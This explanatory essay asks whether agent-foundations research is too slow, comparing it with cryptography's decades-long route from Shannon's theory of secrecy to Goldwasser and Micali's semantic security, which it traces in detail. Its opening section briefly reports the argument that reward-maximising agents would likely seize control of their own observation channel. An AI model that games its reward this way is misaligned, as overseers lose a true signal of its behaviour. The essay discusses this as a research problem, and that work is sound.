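# Is agent foundations too slow? The comparison with cryptography's path from Shannon to semantic security

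## What does the comparison with cryptography claim?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that looks for exact mathematical concepts for agents, which are systems that reason, plan and are part of the world they act in. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published an agenda under that name in 2014 and employed the field's main team until 2024. Supporters want to find these concepts before anyone builds AI that outperforms humans in every area. Twelve years after the agenda was published, researchers are still looking, and people inside and outside the field ask whether the work is too slow.

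The comparison uses cryptography's history to judge whether agent foundations is too slow. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) says that cryptography began with simple codes and ciphers and now relies on advanced mathematics to protect data from unauthorised access or tampering. Claude Shannon published a mathematical theory of secrecy in 1949, and Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave a workable definition of secure encryption thirty-three years later, in 1982. People generally don't consider cryptography a failure because of that gap.

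### What agent foundations is looking for

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the obstacles to improving on traditional theories of rational action, says that those theories treat every agent like a chess player sitting outside the board. The pieces can't harm the player, she can hold the whole board in her head, and she doesn't have to reason about herself as one of the pieces. A real agent is smaller than its environment, so its model of the world has to fit inside a part of that world. It also has to reason about itself as a physical object, with parts that someone can modify and that may work against each other.

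Even ordinary words are hard to define in this setting. The Alignment Forum's page on *Agent Foundations* illustrates the difficulty of saying what a goal is with a machine that should maximise the amount of diamond in the world. Its makers describe diamond in terms of classical physics. When the machine discovers quantum mechanics, nothing in its new model matches the old description, so it may be left with nothing to maximise. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, call this the ontology identification problem, which is how to find the things a goal refers to inside a model of the world that uses different terms.

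Ray Solomonoff's work from 1964 gives an idea of what an answer would look like. He formalized the question of how an ideal reasoner should learn about an unknown environment. In each turn the reasoner sees one bit (a 0 or a 1) and must predict the bits that follow. The possible environments are all those that a computer program could generate, simpler ones get more weight, and the score depends on the predictions. This specifies what the reasoner considers possible, how likely it finds each possibility, and what counts as doing well. But Solomonoff's reasoner is outside its environment, like the chess player. If the reasoner is inside, only environments that contain it are possible, and Soares and Fallenstein listed two questions as an open problem: which environments those are and how to weigh them.

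They also describe an exact definition that still goes wrong. In 2007, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed measuring intelligence by how much reward an agent collects across many environments, where the agent reads the reward from its own observations. Soares and Fallenstein object that the top scorers would probably be agents that seize control of their observation channel, since that is the surest way to see high rewards. Some researchers in the field call a formal definition that holds up under this sort of pressure a "True Name".

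MIRI calls the activity as a whole deconfusion. Nate Soares explained the term in a 2018 research update, which several MIRI staff wrote together and he endorsed, as reaching the point where one can "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense." His example is infinity. If eight plus infinity is still infinity, then subtracting infinity from both sides seems to give eight equals zero, and the best mathematicians of 1700 were as confused about this as a child is today. Georg Cantor's later work resolved the confusion. Two collections have the same size if one can pair off their members, an infinite list with eight extra items still pairs off with the original list, and subtracting one infinite size from another has no single answer. A student can now learn this in an afternoon, and being able to pass on an understanding so easily is a large part of what Soares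 values.

### Why the concepts should come before the systems

Soares and Fallenstein concede that engineers often build first and understand later. They claim only that certain theoretical insights have to come first where mistakes can kill people. They illustrate this with an experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002. A search algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Instead, it turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified the signals of nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution. So for systems that search better than their designers do, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

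Besides testing, they want an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an account of why this particular system can be expected to solve it. The account has to wait until the system exists, but the statement can be written earlier, and agent foundations is an attempt to do that. They add that handing the job to AI systems is not a solution, because it is risky to delegate a task before understanding exactly what it is.

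This explains why so much of the work looks remote from real machines. Soares wrote in *MIRI's Approach* (2015) that the institute picks its problems by asking what would remain unsolved even if the challenge were much simpler, for example with plenty of computing power and very simple goals. If nobody can write down a solution under those conditions, the obstacle is probably conceptual.

### What a definition does in cryptography

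Suppose a woman selling her house sends her lawyer an encrypted message that says either "accept" or "refuse", and the buyer gets a copy. What must be true for the message to count as secret?

Requiring only that the buyer cannot decode the message is too weak. If the cipher turns the same word into the same string every time, a buyer who saw last week's refusal will recognise this week's without decoding anything. Requiring that he cannot work out any single letter is also too weak. If the message is a price and he only wants to know whether it is below 300,000, he may be able to tell that while being unsure of every digit.

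Shannon answered by comparing what the buyer believes before and after seeing the ciphertext. If he gave acceptance a 70% chance before, he must still give it 70% afterwards, whatever the ciphertext looks like. In symbols, P(message | ciphertext) = P(message) for every message and every ciphertext. Shannon called this perfect secrecy. Goldwasser and Micali's later condition, semantic security, is a similar requirement for attackers with limited computing time.

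Cryptographers call a statement of this kind a security definition. It fixes what an attacker may do (here, study one ciphertext for as long as he likes) and what counts as success (here, any shift in the odds). Without such a definition, "secure" means only that nobody has broken the scheme yet. Once there is one, designers can try to prove that a scheme meets it, critics can try to refute that, and two schemes can be compared by the same standard. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Durak and colleagues (2026) complain that proposals for limiting what AI agents are permitted to do are hard to compare in this way because they share no formal basis.

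Researchers in agent foundations want statements of the same kind about agents. They have pieces of them, but no agreed definition of a trustworthy agent that could do for agents what semantic security does for cryptography.

### Three arguments from the same dates

The argument for patience runs roughly as follows.

1. Cryptography is a mature field, and its central goal now has an exact definition.
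2. It needed about three decades, from 1949 to 1982, to get from a mathematical theory of secrecy to a workable definition.
3. Agent foundations faces a task of the same kind and has had little more than a decade.
4. So the lack of a finished definition is no sign that agent foundations has failed.

The comparison removes a piece of evidence against agent foundations but adds none in its favour, since a doomed programme would also have nothing finished after twelve years. The argument depends on the two tasks being of the same kind, and calendar years are a poor guide to that, because a field can be slow when its ideas are hard, when hardly anyone is working on them, or when a tool is missing. Whitfield Diffie, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, attributes cryptography's slow development to a missing tool. He argues in *PQC in Context* (2026) that one cannot really do cryptography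 without machine computing. He is explaining a much longer delay, though, going back to al-Kindi in Baghdad and Alberti in Renaissance Italy. Computers already existed in 1949, so his answer does less to explain the years after Shannon.

Critics who argue from the deadline can grant all of this and still object.

1. More than a decade of work on agent foundations has produced little that amounts to a usable definition.
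2. Few people outside the field use what it has produced.
3. Very capable AI will probably arrive well before another two decades have passed.
4. Concepts that arrive after the systems cannot guide how people build them.
5. So the field is too slow for its own purpose, however long cryptography took.

The charge that agent foundations is too slow combines two complaints. The first is that the work shows little promise, which a strong new result would answer. The second is that even promising work will come too late, which only a faster pace or a later deadline would answer. Supporters concede a good deal on both. *Deconfusion* reports that researchers in the field have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but admits that the work has not succeeded yet. In a 2018 update, Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would see its research as of academic interest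 only, and also wrote that "haste is essential." By contrast, the 2014 agenda had discussed why anyone should start now if smarter-than-human AI was likely to be decades away.

Then there is a reading on which the precedent is itself bad news.

1. Secure encryption was the easier thing to define, because cryptographers can write down a scheme, run it and let other people attack it.
2. They needed decades all the same.
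3. A harder problem should take longer, unless many more people work on it or they have much better tools.
4. So we should expect agent foundations to need more than thirty years, and it may not get them.

This argument relies on the same history as the argument for patience and differs only in how it interprets the thirty-three years. Advocates of patience see them as time that agent foundations has not yet used up, while pessimists see them as closer to a minimum. The pessimists' case depends on the claim that encryption was easier, which has some support from within agent foundations. Alex Altair, who works in the field, titled a 2025 essay *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*. A scientific theory has to make correct predictions, and a theorem has to follow from its axioms. If the field is neither science nor mathematics, neither test is enough to show that a proposed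 definition of an agent is the right one.

### Who draws the parallel

The thirty-year figure is the difference between two publication dates. It is safest to treat the argument for patience as one that anyone can make from those dates, rather than as a particular researcher's position.

The 2014 agenda does appeal to Shannon, but to his 1950 paper on chess. Soares and Fallenstein begin with Edgar Allan Poe, who argued in 1836 that no mere machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move, and certainly not the opponent's reply, follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described an idealised solution, which lists every legal move, every reply to it, and so on until each line of play ends. It marks each ending as a win, a loss or a draw, then works backwards, choosing the best option for whichever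 side is to move. No computer can build the whole tree of moves, but the tree defines exactly what a best move is, and so what a practical shortcut is trying to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein want to do the same for general intelligence.

The chess example supports doing theory before practice well, but it is much less useful for judging pace. The rules of chess and the definition of checkmate already existed, so Shannon had only to find a method. The people who defined secrecy had to find the goal as well, and agent foundations is in the same position.

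Soares's 2018 examples come closer. Michael Faraday explored electromagnetism using an intuition that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and expressed the content in a few lines of mathematics. Archimedes did useful work in what we now call calculus some two thousand years before teachers could pass it on to students. In both cases, Soares argues, the field grew quickly once researchers could communicate the ideas accurately. This is an argument about the value of formalisation. The examples give no reassurance about how long formalisation takes, especially the Archimedes one, and history remembers them because the formal theory eventually arrived.

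The pessimistic version appears in online forums where alignment researchers argue. The worry is that even cryptography took decades to refine its idea of security, and that the corresponding ideas in AI alignment will be many times harder to define and test. The same forums contain another comparison with cryptography, unrelated to pace: in both fields, a design must withstand something that searches hard for the one case its makers overlooked.

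Cryptographers have also joined the debate, mostly in favour of exactness. Diffie gave a keynote called "Security For AI Agents" at a Beijing conference in June 2026, which HyperAI Super Neural's *From Wudao to Wujie* (2026) summarises as a case for formal methods and stronger confinement of agents. Goldwasser is more doubtful about the goal of alignment. In remarks reproduced in a blog post, *Slipping past security targets* (2025), she says of the common description of alignment as agreement with human values, "I don't even know what that means". Her doubt applies less to agent foundations than it might seem to, because Soares and Fallenstein put the definition of good values in a separate part of their agenda and gave most of their attention to the prior question of how to design a system that reliably pursues any given goal.

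## How did cryptography get from Shannon to a definition of secure encryption?

In 1949, Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* published a definition of secrecy from a confidential report he had written at the end of the Second World War. His footnote dates the report to 1946, but Diffie (2015), in *Preface to Claude Shannon’s A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, dates it to 1945. Diffie adds that, contrary to a common impression, Shannon developed information theory because he needed it for ciphers, and much of his 1948 paper on communication came out of the cipher report. The 1982 definition came thirty-three years after the 1949 paper, or thirty-seven years after the report if it dates from 1945.

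### Perfect secrecy and the keys it needs

Shannon defined a cipher as a set of reversible transformations, one for each key. The sender picks a key at random, sends it to the receiver by a safe route such as a messenger, then sends the transformed message over a channel the enemy can tap. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the whole system and lacks only the key. He called this assumption pessimistic and hence safe, but realistic in the long run, since an enemy will probably work out the system eventually.

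His condition for perfect secrecy, Pr[M = m | C = c] = Pr[M = m] for every message m and every ciphertext c, refers to what the enemy believed beforehand. Bayes' theorem turns it into a form that a designer can check without knowing those beliefs:

Pr[C = c | M = m] = Pr[C = c]

In words, a given ciphertext has to be equally likely whichever message the sender chose.

It follows that there must be at least as many keys as messages. Suppose there are n possible messages. Any single key must turn them into n different ciphertexts, or the receiver couldn't tell them apart, so at least n ciphertexts can occur. Each message must be able to turn into every one of those ciphertexts, because otherwise an enemy who saw a ciphertext the message can't produce would rule that message out. Since each key turns a given message into only one ciphertext, there must be at least n keys.

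The house seller who will write either "accept" or "refuse" needs only two keys. Under one key, A means accept and B means refuse, and under the other the meanings are swapped. If she and her lawyer chose the key by tossing a coin, a buyer who sees A learns nothing about her answer. A long letter needs a key as long as the text, unless they first compress the text to remove the language's redundancy, and no part of the key can be reused. This method is the one-time pad, which existed well before Shannon explained why it works.

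### Secrecy that depends on hard work

Most ciphers use short keys, and Shannon showed how little ciphertext can then be enough to determine the message. In one example, he took a passage beginning "creases to" and shifted every letter by the same secret number of places in the alphabet. An enemy who sees one letter of the ciphertext has 26 candidates for the shift. After four letters, two plausible candidates remain, and after five, only one does. The ciphertext then contains enough information to recover the message, and only the work of recovering it keeps the message secret.

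The last part of Shannon's paper is about the work needed to break a cipher. The number of keys is a bad measure of this work. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! keys (about 4 followed by 26 zeros), and a machine that tried one every microsecond would need more than six trillion years on average to find the right one. But if the analyst can test guesses about part of the key, and each test rules out half of the remaining keys, he needs only about 88 tests. Resisting the known methods isn't enough either. Many ciphers designed to do so fell to new methods, so the designer must be sure that no method will break the cipher easily.

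Shannon saw two ways to get that assurance. One was to describe the possible attacks in terms general enough to cover anything the enemy might try. The other was to build the cipher so that breaking it would involve solving "some problem known to be laborious", such as a large and complicated system of simultaneous equations. Cryptographers now call the second kind of argument a reduction, and nearly all their proofs take that form. Shannon couldn't yet carry one out. He wrote that "it is difficult to define the pertinent ideas involved with sufficient precision", and he offered general principles instead of the theorems he would have liked.

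Shannon's paper therefore contains two standards of security, which he never combined. In the theoretical part, the enemy has unlimited time and succeeds if the ciphertext changes the odds he assigns to any possible message. In the practical part, the enemy has limited time, but Shannon measures only the work needed to find the key, and an enemy may learn a good deal without finding it. Semantic security later combined the time-limited enemy with the stricter definition of success.

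### Public keys

Showing that a problem takes a lot of work to solve by any possible method requires a theory of how hard problems are. Computer scientists built one in the 1960s and 1970s. Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, dates one of its central ideas, NP-completeness, to work by Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin around 1971. The theory treats a method as efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. It also made reductions routine. A reduction shows that problem B is at least as hard as problem A by showing how an efficient method for B would yield an efficient method for A.

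In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Diffie and Hellman applied this theory to ciphers. They called a system unconditionally secure if it withstands an attacker with unlimited computation, as the one-time pad does, and computationally secure if an attacker could break it in principle but would need too much computation to do so in practice. They also worried about how to deliver keys. A network of n users contains (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a thousand people who all want to write to one another privately would need 499,500 keys, each delivered in advance. They proposed giving each user two keys instead, a public one that anyone can look up and use to encrypt messages to that user, and a private one that only the user has and that decrypts them.

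They admitted that the problem of building such a system was "still largely open", but they hoped for "provably secure cryptosystems, changing this ancient art into a science". They sorted attackers by what they have to work with: ciphertexts alone, ciphertexts with the matching messages, or the ability to get messages of their own choosing encrypted. A security definition also has to specify what counts as a successful attack, and they described that only in ordinary words.

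Two constructions soon followed. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the first, RSA, in 1978. The key's owner multiplies two large primes to get N, publishes N and an exponent s, and keeps the primes secret. To encrypt a number m, the sender computes mˢ mod N, the remainder after dividing mˢ by N. Anyone who knows the primes can easily undo this, but nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to do it without them. Michael Rabin then suggested the exponent 2, so that encrypting means squaring, and proved that a program that finds square roots modulo N for even a small share of squares could be used to factor N.

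For example, if N is 77, you might secretly pick 5, square it, and ask the program for a square root of 25 modulo 77. The four roots are 5, 16, 61 and 72. The program can't determine from 25 which one you picked, so half the time it returns 16 or 61. If it returns 16, you take the difference between 16 and 5, which is 11, and their sum, which is 21. The greatest common divisors of these numbers with 77 are 11 and 7, which are the factors of 77. The same steps work with large numbers, and if the program fails or returns a root you can't use, you pick another number and try again.

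Thirty years after Shannon's suggestion, this was a reduction to a problem that people had good reason to think laborious. *Probabilistic Encryption* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1984) describes a gap in it. Rabin's theorem is about random numbers, and messages aren't random. Suppose a program could find a square root only when the root spelled out an English sentence. It could decrypt English messages but would be useless for factoring. Given the square of a sentence, it would return the sentence you already had. Given the square of a random number, it would return nothing, because almost certainly none of the four roots would be a sentence. So the scheme could be insecure for English messages even though the theorem is true.

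### Marked cards

The problem of playing poker without cards did more than any of this to show what was missing. In *Mental Poker*, Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) asked whether two people who don't trust each other can play a fair game over the telephone. In the abstract, they report both a rigorous proof that this is impossible and a "correct & complete protocol" for doing it. Both answers are right in a sense, because the proof assumes players with unlimited computing power and the protocol doesn't.

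In the protocol, Alice encrypts each of the 52 cards separately, shuffles the results and sends them to Bob. Bob picks five for her, which she decrypts. He picks another five for himself, adds a layer of his own encryption and sends them to Alice. She removes her layer without being able to see the cards, and Bob then removes his. The layers can come off in either order because both players encrypt by raising numbers to a secret power modulo the same large prime, and the order of the powers doesn't change the result.

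Richard Lipton soon noticed that the cards were marked. Fortune and Merritt (1985) explain in *Poker Protocols* that the marks are quadratic residues, the numbers that are squares modulo the prime. Modulo 11, for example, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. The secret powers are always odd, and an odd power of a square is a square while an odd power of a non-square is not. If Alice's power is 3, card 4 becomes 9, another square, and card 2 becomes 8, another non-square. Testing whether a number is a square modulo a prime is quick, so Bob can note in advance which cards are squares and then test the encrypted deck. He learns about one bit of information per card without decrypting anything, which is enough to help him in poker.

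Lipton discussed numbering the cards so that all of them are squares, but pointed out that this gave no guarantee against other leaks. In *Cheating at Mental Poker*, Coppersmith found two more ways to cheat if the players are careless. One works when the prime minus one has a small prime divisor. In the other, the cheater adds random-looking bits of his own choosing to the names of the cards. According to Rogaway, the whole field worked at the time by proposing a scheme, waiting for an attack, revising the scheme and waiting again. The abstract used the word "correct", but nobody had stated exactly what a correct protocol has to hide.

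### Why encryption needs a coin toss

Public keys also made a much simpler attack possible. Suppose the house seller encrypts "refuse" with her lawyer's public key. The buyer, who also has that key, can encrypt both "accept" and "refuse" and see which result matches the message he intercepted. If the message is a price in whole thousands below a million, he needs at most a thousand tries, which a computer can do almost at once. The attack works however hard the function is to invert, because he never has to invert it.

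The attack works on any scheme that always encrypts a given message to the same ciphertext. Goldwasser and Micali point out that such a scheme reveals something about the message even when there are too many possible messages to guess. For example, whether a message encrypts to an even number is a fact about that message, and anyone who sees the ciphertext can check it.

They then tried to hide a single bit, a problem they credit to Gilles Brassard. Putting the bit at an agreed place in a long random number and encrypting the number isn't always safe, because a function can be hard to invert and still reveal particular bits. For example, with a large prime p and a suitable base g, recovering x from gˣ mod p is believed to be hard. Yet the last bit of x is easy to find, as in Lipton's leak, because gˣ is a square mod p exactly when x is even. Hiding the bit at a random place, and using the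 first seven bits of the number to record its position, isn't safe in general either.

The solution is to give each message many possible ciphertexts and choose one at random. Shannon knew of such ciphers, in which the encipherer can choose among several substitutes, but he set them aside because they would complicate his theory without changing its basic results. He was right for his problem, since perfect secrecy doesn't require them. Choosing the ciphertext at random becomes necessary only when the enemy can encrypt messages himself.

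Goldwasser and Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, had three failures to work from: the sparse messages, the marked cards, and the guess that an attacker can check. A good definition had to exclude all three. People had built the schemes first and defined security afterwards, which is the opposite of the order that agent foundations researchers hope for.

### The definition

Goldwasser and Micali (1982), in *Probabilistic encryption & how to play mental poker keeping secret all partial information*, required that an adversary who knows the encryption algorithm and sees the ciphertext should obtain no information about the message. Their 1984 journal version defines this requirement precisely by comparing two guessing games.

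In one game a message is drawn at random from a source whose probabilities the adversary knows, and he has to guess some fact about it, f(m), without seeing anything. The best he can do is to name the likeliest answer. If f(m) is "the price is below 300,000" and that is true of 70% of the messages, he says yes and is right 70% of the time. In the other game he also gets the public key and the ciphertext, and may choose the function f himself once he has seen the key. The scheme is semantically secure if no efficient adversary does noticeably better in the second game than anyone can do in the first:

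Pr[A(key, c) = f(m)] ≤ maxᵥ Pr[f(m) = v] + ε

Here A is the adversary's program, and ε is a negligible quantity, meaning it shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length as keys get longer. The definition needs ε because an adversary can always guess the private key by luck. The inequality has to hold for every source of messages and every f, even an f that no computer could calculate. This resolves both Rabin's difficulty with English sentences and the problem of the marked cards, since a card's colour is one possible f.

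Nobody can check a scheme against every possible f one at a time, so they also gave a second condition, which they called polynomial security. Cryptographers usually present it as a game.

1. The attacker receives the public key and names two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
2. A referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of the two and hands over the ciphertext.
3. The attacker says which message it was.

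The scheme passes if no efficient attacker is right noticeably more than half the time. Any deterministic scheme fails, including plain RSA, because an attacker can encrypt both messages, compare the results with the ciphertext, and answer correctly every time.

Goldwasser and Micali proved that an encryption scheme that is secure in this game hides every fact about a message. Suppose some program could extract a fact f(m) from the ciphertext of a message m more often than guessing allows. Then its answers can't have the same distribution for all messages. By trying random pairs, an attacker can find two messages for which the program gives some particular answer at noticeably different rates, and can use that pair to win the game.

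### The scheme in small numbers

The scheme they proved secure uses the property that had spoiled the poker game, whether a number is a square modulo another number. This is easy to determine modulo a prime. Modulo a product of two primes, it appears to be hard unless you know the primes. Someone who knows them can check each prime separately, because a number is a square modulo the product exactly when it is a square modulo both primes.

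If the private primes are 7 and 11, then N = 77. The owner also publishes a number y that is a non-square modulo both primes, such as 76. Dividing 76 by 7 leaves 6, which is not among the squares modulo 7 (1, 2 and 4). Dividing it by 11 leaves 10, which is not among the squares modulo 11 (1, 3, 4, 5 and 9). y must be a non-square modulo both primes because anyone can use a quick test called the Jacobi symbol to identify numbers that are a square modulo only one of them, without factoring N.

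To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random r that shares no factor with N. A 0 becomes r² mod N, and a 1 becomes y·r² mod N. With N = 77, y = 76 and r = 5, a 0 becomes 25, and a 1 becomes 52, the remainder when 76 × 25 = 1,900 is divided by 77. Other choices of r give other pairs of ciphertexts.

| r | Ciphertext of 0 | Remainder modulo 7 | Ciphertext of 1 | Remainder modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
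| 5 | 25 | 4 | 52 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 73 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | 68 | 5 |

The owner decrypts with one of her primes. Since 25 leaves 4 when divided by 7, and 4 is a square, the bit is 0. Since 52 leaves 3, which is not among 1, 2 and 4, the bit is 1. (The 1984 paper has a slip here. Its encryption rule turns a 1 into a non-square, as in this example, but its decryption rule reads a non-square as 0.)

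Each bit has 15 possible ciphertexts in this toy version. An eavesdropper who sees 25 and encrypts a 0 for himself may well get 4 or 9, and he learns nothing from the mismatch. With primes of a realistic size, the number of possible ciphertexts is astronomical. Each bit of the message becomes a number as long as N, which is about two thousand bits with the key sizes now common for RSA. The scheme showed that encryption could meet the definition, but this expansion made it inconvenient for ordinary messages.

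### Why breaking it would solve an old problem

The security proof is the kind of argument Shannon had described. Suppose a program T can tell encryptions of 1011 from encryptions of 0010, answering yes on 60% of the former and 50% of the latter. Changing one bit at a time turns 1011 into 0011 and then into 0010. The rate of yes answers drops by ten percentage points over these two steps, so at least one step accounts for five points or more. Suppose it is the step from 1011 to 0011, where only the first bit differs.

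Somebody now gives you a number z that passes the Jacobi test and asks whether it is a square modulo N. You don't know the factors of N. You put z first, encrypt the bits 0, 1 and 1 yourself with the public key, and run T on the four numbers. If z is a non-square, the four numbers encrypt 1011. If z is a square, they encrypt 0011. T outputs yes more often in the first case, so its output is evidence about whether z is a square.

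A single run is weak evidence, and T might do badly on this particular z. Goldwasser and Micali solve both problems by multiplying z by a fresh random square before each run. The product is a random square if z is a square and a random non-square otherwise, so you can run T on as many of these products as you like and count the answers. With messages of 1,000 bits, a gap of ten percentage points may be spread over 1,000 steps, which leaves as little as a hundredth of a point for the step with the largest gap. Detecting that takes something like a hundred million runs, but the number grows only as a power of the message length, which is efficient by the standards of the theory.

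So an efficient attack on the encryption gives an efficient way to recognise squares modulo N. Carl Friedrich Gauss discussed that problem in 1801, and mathematicians have not found an efficient method for ordinary computers. Goldwasser and Micali openly assumed that none exists. Complexity theory had not proved even modest lower bounds for natural NP-complete problems, so they relied on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve efficiently for centuries. The assumption could still fail. A large quantum computer would factor N and decrypt every message, without contradicting the proof.

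The proof does rule out shortcuts that avoid solving the hard problem, like the one Lipton found in mental poker. In the same 1982 paper, Goldwasser and Micali gave a new poker protocol that, under their assumption, provably hides all partial information about the cards. Fortune and Merritt report that it worked only for two players, and that later protocols for more players had trouble with players who conspire.

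Rogaway (2004), in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, writes that definitions emerged "rather suddenly" in 1982 and that a science of cryptography was born in an instant. He qualifies this in a footnote, noting that several earlier papers set the stage and that Manuel Blum, Micali and Andrew Yao were doing similar work on random-looking numbers at nearly the same time. The work from 1976 onwards supports the footnote, since Diffie and Hellman had already described the limited attacker, Rabin had given a reduction, and Lipton had shown that a single leaked bit matters. The new step was to combine these ideas in one exact definition and then satisfy it.

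### Repairs after 1982

Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 paper proves that a scheme that passes the two-message game is semantically secure. It doesn't prove the converse, which was false under the definitions as they had written them. Later accounts, including Rogaway's, nevertheless credit them with showing that their definitions were equivalent.

The trouble was that the two definitions fix the messages at different times. Suppose a scheme's public key contains a long random string, and its encryption routine adds a visible mark whenever the message is that string. In the 1984 version of semantic security, the source of messages is settled before anyone generates the key, so the message is practically never the marked one and the flaw does no harm. In the game, the attacker reads the public key first, so he can name the marked string as one of his two messages and win every time. Robert Sloan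 studied the mismatch, and in 1988, six years after the story is usually said to end, he, Micali and Charles Rackoff published repaired versions that are equivalent to each other and to a third definition, by Yao. The equivalence of three such different definitions was good evidence that cryptographers had found the right concept.

Another weakness was that the definition gave no key sizes. It requires only that an attacker's advantage become negligible as keys grow, so a scheme can satisfy it and still be breakable at every key length people actually use. Rogaway thinks this style of definition put off practitioners and helped theorists and practitioners drift into separate conferences. He and Mihir Bellare promoted an alternative called concrete security, which gives each attacker's advantage as a number and leaves the user to decide how much risk is acceptable. In 1997 they and two colleagues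 adapted Goldwasser and Micali's definition to encryption with a shared secret key, the setting Shannon had started from.

The most consequential gap in Goldwasser and Micali's definition was that it covered only attackers who tap the line and compute. In their closing remarks, they mention attackers who break a scheme by communicating with its users, and point to a modified model, developed with Po Tong, that they said would resist even an attacker who can get ciphertexts decrypted.

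Their own scheme is not secure against such an attacker. Suppose he has intercepted 25 and wants to know the bit. He multiplies it by 4, a square, and gets 100, which is 23 modulo 77. This is another ciphertext of the same bit, but it looks unrelated to the original. If he can persuade the owner to decrypt 23, perhaps by passing it off as his own message, he learns the bit. He can also flip the bit without knowing what it was, by multiplying 25 by 76 to get 52. Whether the ability to re-encrypt other people's ciphertexts is a flaw depends on the definition of security, and the 1984 paper presents it as an attractive property because Micali and two colleagues had used it to let two parties exchange a secret bit fairly.

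Cryptographers developed separate definitions of security against these attacks around 1990. Moni Naor and Moti Yung gave a provably secure construction for the case where the attacker can request decryptions only before he sees the ciphertext he wants to break. Rackoff and Daniel Simon then let him keep requesting decryptions after he sees it, for any ciphertext except the target itself. The game is otherwise the same as in 1982. For some years many people thought the stronger definitions were mainly of theoretical interest, since it seemed unlikely that anyone would decrypt messages on request for an enemy.

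In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that web servers were leaking information about the decryptions of ciphertexts an attacker chose. The version of RSA that protected web traffic put a fixed opening and some random filler in front of each message before encrypting it. If a decrypted message lacked that opening, the server returned an error. An attacker could record a ciphertext, multiply it by the encryption of a number he chose, send the product to the server and watch for the error. Each time there was none, he knew that the message times his number fell within a narrow range. After roughly a million queries, only one possible message was left. The designers had used random filler to stop attackers from encrypting guesses and comparing the results, the problem identified in 1982, but they had not yet dealt with attackers who learn from the decryption of ciphertexts they choose, the problem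 identified in 1990.

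## How many people and years went into each effort?

Cryptographers arrived at their definition of secure encryption in 1982, thirty-three years after Shannon's paper and perhaps thirty-seven after his classified report. If we start with Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* in 1976, it took only six years. If we instead count until the definition covered attackers who can get ciphertexts decrypted, the end date is about 1991, forty-two years after Shannon's paper.

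Wigderson (2008), in *Brief History of the Foundations of Cryptography*, calls the 1980s "the first decade of the field", by which he means the study of how security depends on the difficulty of computational problems. By his dating, there was no long wait for the definition of semantic security, because it came almost at the start.

The long gap between Shannon's work and semantic security supports the argument for patience only if people were working on the problem for most of that time. Hardly anyone was working on it publicly.

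### Why so little happened in public after 1949

Diffie's *Foreword* (1996) to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* calls the public literature from 1949 to 1967 "barren". Before the First World War, cryptographers published much as other researchers did. Afterwards the US Army and Navy took the lead and worked in secret, and by the end of the Second World War almost nothing of importance appeared in print. Shannon's paper was the exception, and Diffie suspects that the government declassified it by mistake. McCurley's (1998) list of milestones after Shannon begins in 1974.

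There was also little civilian demand for cryptography. Diffie and Hellman write in *Privacy and Authentication* (1979) that until recently it had interested mainly soldiers and diplomats. From 1952, for example, Horst Feistel led an Air Force group that used it to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. A radar sent each plane a random number and checked whether the plane encrypted it correctly.

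Public research in cryptography revived slowly. In 1967 David Kahn published *The Codebreakers*, a history that contained no new technical ideas but reached tens of thousands of readers, and a trickle of papers followed. Feistel moved to IBM around the same time, and by the early 1970s the company had released several of his group's reports. When Diffie entered the field in late 1972, he found a few classic papers and some obscure technical reports, but no modern textbook.

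Diffie adds a reason unrelated to governments. It's easy to propose a cipher that looks unbreakable, and many academic designs were so complicated that nobody knew where to begin attacking them, so researchers couldn't compete by breaking one another's work. Public-key cryptography gave them a problem that looked hard, so anyone who solved it would get credit for being clever. He thinks this is why the number of people in the field then rose so fast.

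Cryptographers also lacked a tool, namely functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, Diffie (1988) recalls how he and Hellman looked for them. He went through the chapter on NP-complete problems in a computer science textbook and picked the knapsack problem, in which you have to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. John Gill, a colleague at Stanford, suggested raising a number to a secret power, and Donald Knuth, also at Stanford, suggested multiplying two primes.

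The theory of NP-completeness dates from around 1971, so nobody could have used it in 1955. Semantic security depends heavily on complexity theory, since its definition refers to efficient attackers. If we count from when that theory was in place, cryptography took about eleven years to reach semantic security.

### What the British government already had

Governments kept working on cryptography through the barren years. According to Communications of the ACM, government researchers did almost all the leading work until Hellman's group and others moved it into universities and companies. In the best-known example, three people at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman did. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

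Ellis, one of the three, explains in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s everyone, himself included, thought it obvious that two people can't communicate securely without sharing a secret first, so nobody looked for a way to do it. Then he came across a wartime report from Bell Telephone about protecting phone calls. In its scheme, the receiver adds noise to the line while the other person speaks, and subtracts it at his own end. An eavesdropper hears only the noise, although the two speakers share no secret.

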